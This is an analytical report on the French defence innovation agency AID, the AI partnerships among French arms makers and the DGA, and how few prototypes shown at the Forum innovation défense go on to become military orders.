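The most prominent AI agreement between large French arms companies is between Dassault Aviation and cortAIx, Thales's AI accelerator. The heads of Dassault and Thales signed it on 18 November 2025 and announced it a week later. It covers AI to help with observation, situation analysis, decision-making, planning and control in crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The announcement, which EDR Magazine published as *Dassault Aviation and cortAIx sign a strategic partnership for a sovereign AI* (2025), does not mention AID. The only public funding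 it mentions comes from the European Defence Fund, which supports research programmes that the companies presented at the event.

Dassault and Thales promise "controlled and supervised" AI but do not define the phrase. In its annual report, Dassault Aviation describes supervised AI as AI that leaves people in charge of decisions. This could mean that a pilot must approve each action a drone proposes, or that the pilot can only stop a drone that acts by itself. In fast combat, a pilot may not have time even to stop the drone, and the companies do not say which design they have in mind.

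They also do not commit to any test or technical standard, or name a body that would check the result, so for now outsiders cannot test their stated intention to make the AI "controlled and supervised". They promise to follow national and European ethical principles and regulations, and cite the European Union's AI Act. That law exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it offers little assurance about a combat aircraft.

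Dassault announced another partnership in January 2026, with the drone maker Harmattan AI, to speed up the integration of AI and supervised autonomy into aircraft systems. The DGA had already awarded Harmattan a contract on 30 June 2025, after a European tender, and ordered 1,000 small quadcopters for the army, according to the ministère des Armées' *La Direction générale de l'armement commande 1 000 drones du combattant* (2025). Naval Group and Thales reached their own agreement in February 2026.

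In the DGA's deal with Airbus, by contrast, the state is the buyer. In December 2025 Airbus (2025) announced a framework contract worth up to €50 million to add AI to systems it has supplied to the French forces, including weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems. Airbus and the DGA are working with AMIAD, and the announcement does not mention AID.

Airbus will first work on Spationav, a system that monitors ships around the French coast. It will add AI that automatically merges Spationav's data with satellite surveillance data. Later work might include software that helps manage military telecommunications networks in real time.

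Paying Airbus to add AI to its systems is practical because its engineers know them best, but it also reflects how hard the work is for anyone else. Allizard and Jourda heard that the Mirage 2000D, a Dassault aircraft from the 1980s, can serve as a test bed for onboard AI because its system is open to additions. Most other French military aircraft have closed, proprietary systems. A startup with good software, or even AMIAD, may therefore need the manufacturer's cooperation to install anything on board.

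## How quickly do prototypes become military orders?

AID can often get a prototype to military users within a year or two, but a bulk order takes longer, and most projects have not led to one. Between 2022 and 2025, the agency selected about 600 acceleration projects and counted 65 projects as scaled up, though not all of those 65 were finished products.

### The Forum innovation défense

The easiest place to see AID's prototypes is the Forum innovation défense, a fair the ministry holds every two years. The fifth edition took place in Paris from 27 to 29 November 2025. It showed 123 projects and drew more than 7,000 people, according to Theatrum Belli, up from about 100 projects and more than 6,000 people in 2023. The first two days were for professionals and the third was for the public. Startups probably go mainly to meet officers, investors and large arms companies in one place.

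AID organises the forum with the DGA and the ministry's communications department. The exhibits come from all over the ministry, so a project with a stand there has the ministry's support, but AID did not necessarily pay for it.

In 2025, the Ministère des Armées highlighted several exhibits that use AI or similar software. One, from the Franco-German research institute at Saint-Louis, is a swarm of drones that can watch a sensitive area autonomously by rearranging itself as the situation changes. Another, Single Air Picture, combines data from many sources into one picture of the drones in the sky. Military users had asked for it, which makes it more likely to scale up, since projects cannot do so without their support.

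The forum also featured CoHoMa, an army competition in which teams of people and robots tackle battlefield scenarios. Ten teams took part in the third edition. The organisers concluded that machines can now gather intelligence, keep watch and support troops in contact with the enemy, but cannot fight alone.

An earlier list of exhibits from the Ministère des Armées, undated but apparently for the 2023 forum, includes more AI projects. SMART INFRA analyses video feeds and alerts operators when it detects what they are looking for. DEEP MEMORY uses generative AI to help people learn faster. DIEKB looks for vague or subjective wording in public texts, as a possible sign of disinformation.

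### What happened to the AI exhibits

There is no public sign that the forces have ordered SMART INFRA or DEEP MEMORY. Neither appears among the scaled-up projects that the ministry described for 2023 and 2024, or in Theatrum Belli's summary for 2025. Those accounts cover only some projects, so a small purchase could have gone unreported.

REC-AUTO, the target-recognition software, was also on the earlier list. In 2025 it was still a project.

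D-STRESS seems to have stalled after its development ended. It was meant to detect post-traumatic stress in soldiers early, using AI, virtual reality and physiological measurements. The startup MyReve led the work, which finished in 2023, according to the Ministère des Armées. Two years later the project was shown at the forum, and the ministry was still describing a tool for large-scale use as the goal. Some delay is reasonable because a screening test that misses cases or raises false alarms could do harm, but a startup has to find other income while it waits.

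The AI exhibits that spread fastest were the ones the ministry built itself. GenIAI, its office chatbot, was on the earlier list and is already in wide use. ResIstAnce, from the same in-house team, is a pair of phone applications that work without a network. One translates speech and the other recognises objects of military interest, such as vehicles and weapons. ResIstAnce won a 2024 prize for innovators within the ministry. Neither project had to wait for a supplier contract, which probably saved a good deal of time.

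### What a project needs in order to scale up

A committee decides which projects scale up. Users must first have tested the product in real conditions, and the written statement of need must separate essential quantities from merely important ones. The project also needs solutions for certification and maintenance, and a realistic plan for contracting and funding. Part of the money comes from a dedicated fund, operating since 2022, and part from the ministry's ordinary budgets for equipment and for preparing the forces.

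The committee meets three times a year. Its February meeting fits in with the annual update of military spending plans, and in November it lists candidates for the following year. It meets much less often than the committee that considers AID's innovation contracts, which meets every fortnight, but it has more to decide.

The quantities vary widely. In 2022 the committee backed 57 vehicle power-supply kits, automatic tyre-pressure systems for 350 light armoured vehicles and 260 devices that help snipers correct their aim, according to the Ministère des Armées. In 2023 it financed 4,930 bags for paratroopers to stow their equipment in after landing. Such orders are useful to the units that receive them, but few would sustain a company for long.

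Few of the scaled-up projects that the Ministère des Armées describes involve AI. One that does is LOTAK, an army project that prints realistic dummy munitions for training bomb-disposal teams. It uses AI to model each type from ordinary photographs or video. The army had received the equipment by the time the ministry published its report for 2024.

Rapid Eagle, a drone that catches other drones in a net, scaled up in 2023. It may also use AI, although the ministry does not describe it that way. It searches for its target with an infrared camera, and a human operator confirms the target before the interception starts. Thales developed it with three smaller companies, Squadrone System, Inpixal and Aviation Design. An interceptor of this kind helped protect the 2024 Paris Olympics, so it seems to have gone from approval to use in about a year, probably helped by the fixed date of the Games.

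### About one in nine

AID's own figures allow a rough comparison between the projects it takes on and those it scales up.

| Year | Acceleration projects selected | Projects scaled up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 170 | 17 | 10% |
| 2023 | More than 150 | 15 | 10% |
| 2024 | 120 | 15 | 13% |
| 2025 | 158 | 18 | 11% |
| Total | About 600 | 65 | 11% |

The counts are not exact. The report for 2022 gives 17 scaled-up projects in the director's introduction but 14 in the chapter on the subject. The report for 2023 gives 15 in the introduction and 17 in the chapter. The total is therefore between 62 and 67, and the choice of figures hardly changes the ratio.

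The 11% is not a success rate, partly because the projects that scaled up in a given year began in earlier ones. If every project took two years, the 33 that scaled up in 2024 and 2025 would compare with about 320 selected in 2022 and 2023, giving a similar figure of 10%. But nobody outside the ministry can follow each year's projects to see how long they take.

The two columns also cover different sets of projects. The left-hand column excludes participatory projects, although some scaled-up projects, including LOTAK, began that way. Other products reach the forces without going through the committee. Published accounts of TORNADE, the DGA's large contract with Preligens, do not mention the committee.

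A project that stops has not necessarily failed. One of AID's 2024 projects tested whether specialists could use augmented reality to help military surgeons remotely. The tests confirmed that the idea was useful and led to two new projects, but did not produce a working device. Learning this from a prototype is much cheaper than learning it after a large order. If an agency scaled up nearly everything it tried, it would probably be choosing projects that were too safe.

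Still, the number of projects that scale up has barely changed, even though submissions through AID's single entry point roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to more than 300. This suggests that the main obstacle is now more likely to be the money for a first purchase, or the time a military staff takes to commit to one, than finding ideas.

### The night-vision goggles

Thales's wide-field night-vision goggles, which do not use AI, show how long a project can take even after AID counts it as scaled up. In its report for 2022, the ministry listed French goggles with four tubes and a field of view of more than 120 degrees among the projects scaled up that year. It expected to equip 100 soldiers with them. The report did not name the manufacturer, but the description closely matches the Thales product.

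Thales showed only a mock-up of the goggles at the SOFINS special forces exhibition in 2023. It delivered two prototypes in late 2024, but they still needed some improvements, and the ministry thought a production order might follow by the end of 2025. If these are the goggles from the 2022 list, AID counted them as scaled up about two years before the forces received a prototype.

Thales then brought a production model, called PANORAMIC, to SOFINS in spring 2025. Thales (2025) said that AID had funded all the development, which took just over two years. It also said that the army's technical section and the special forces were still evaluating the goggles. Kotlarski (2025), in *SOFINS 2025*, reported that they were entering serial production. Both can be true, since a company can start production before its home army places an order, and Thales is also offering the goggles abroad.

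No French order for production goggles appears to have been announced since, and the date the ministry had in mind has passed. An order may exist, because special forces often buy small quantities without publicity.

Two years is quick for developing a new optical device, so AID did its part reasonably fast. The evaluation and the decision to buy that followed were slow, and they depend mainly on the forces and the DGA.

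### Money for the middle stages

In their 2023 report for parliament's science office, Tiegna and Haye pointed to a gap between the laboratory (technology readiness level 4) and a realistic demonstration (level 6). Projects stall there because the work is too applied for most research funding and too uncertain for most buyers.

This criticism concerns AID because it runs the schemes meant to fill the gap. It already had RAPID and the ASTRID maturation grants, and in 2023 it added MATHILDE to develop promising research further. But these schemes are small. In 2024, for example, AID funded only nine ASTRID maturation projects.

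The Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, has similarly complained that support stops after the first stage. The fund for scaling up partly addresses this, and AID says the fund grew in 2024. Innovation partnerships such as DANAE can also cover the purchase. AID can propose such contracts, but it still needs a military staff that wants the product and a budget to pay for it. DANAE only began in 2025, so it is too early to know whether it will lead to a large order.

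### Risk and the agency's status

Tiegna and Haye also criticised risk aversion and raised the question of AID's status. AID is a ministry service under the head of the DGA, so it cannot decide its status by itself. This arrangement had not changed by the 2025 forum. Being under the DGA also has an advantage, because the DGA runs the programmes that most new technology eventually has to join.

In the report for 2023, AID's director, Patrick Aufort, said that more than 80% of the technology milestones in planned projects had been successful, which he took as evidence that the ministry was able to take risks. The high success rate could equally mean that the targets were fairly cautious, although a failed milestone in a nuclear or missile project can be very expensive.

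COLIBRI and LARINAE are better evidence of a willingness to take risks. In May 2022 AID asked companies for cheap ways to destroy targets close to the front line (COLIBRI) and further away (LARINAE). It described the effect it wanted and left the design to the companies, rather than writing technical specifications. It chose two groups of companies for COLIBRI in March 2023. Both schemes held their first trials less than a year after the contracts, and the DGA began preparing to buy in bulk.

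Damoclès, shown at the 2025 forum, is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until an operator sends it at a target. It has a range of more than 10 kilometres and can stay in the air for 40 minutes. The ministry called it the first of its kind to be industrialised in France. It almost certainly came out of COLIBRI, because it is meant for the same use. If so, it took three and a half years to get from the call for proposals to an industrial product, which is fast for a new type of weapon. The ministry did not say how many it had ordered.

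This approach suits a small drone better than a fighter aircraft. Some of AID's work is also slow because the science takes a long time to develop. In 2024 the navy received its first quantum gravimeter, an instrument that measures gravity very precisely, and the research behind it goes back to a doctoral thesis begun in 2002.

### Late budgets and unpaid bills

Budget problems cause some delays that have little to do with AID or the quality of a product. In a June 2025 report to the Assemblée nationale, the MP Emeric Salmon described the DGA as efficient and agile but held back by the budget situation. He criticised late budgets and unpaid bills. France began 2025 without a finance law, which limited what the ministry could commit to spending in the first months of the year.

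Emmanuel Chiva, AID's first director and by then head of the DGA, answered questions from members of parliament that same month. He acknowledged that orders bunch together at the end of the year and said that the state pays interest on bills it settles late (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 77*, 2025). Interest is fair compensation for a group the size of Thales, but it does little for a startup with three months' cash left.

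AID committed more in 2025 than in 2024, and the DGA placed orders worth nearly €38 billion, more than twice the previous year's total, according to Theatrum Belli (2026). But these annual totals don't show when small suppliers received their contracts or payments.

### Faster buying, and room for startups' software

In late 2025, the Sénat concluded from the war in Ukraine that France needs innovation that produces results quickly, alongside its long-term projects. It noted that the forces, the DGA and AID had already begun to respond. In 2024 they launched what they call a "revolution in capability affairs" to shorten the time between a trial and entry into service, and they have simplified some procedures. The DGA had created a unit for rapid purchases in 2023. A lack of money may limit how much these changes achieve before 2027, when innovation payments are due to rise faster.

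Testing has also become easier. Companies working on drones and defences against them had asked for somewhere to test under realistic conditions, including jamming, and in 2024 AID and the defence staff started organising test campaigns for them. In 2025 more than 50 companies brought over 100 pieces of equipment to three of these campaigns. A company can now find out much earlier that its drone fails under jamming, though passing does not guarantee a sale.

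The hardest problem for AI startups may be fitting their software into equipment that a large company controls. The French international affairs institute IFRI raised the problem of fit between startups and prime contractors in February 2026. AID has limited power over this because, although it can pay for a startup's software and arrange a trial, the DGA negotiates the contracts for aircraft, ships and vehicles.

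The DGA's review of its contract clauses, which La Lettre reported in November 2026, is meant to open those systems to outside AI. This addresses the problem more directly than another grant scheme would. But new clauses will probably help first with equipment that the DGA has not yet ordered. Opening up a system already in service could mean renegotiating with its manufacturer, then testing and certifying the system again.
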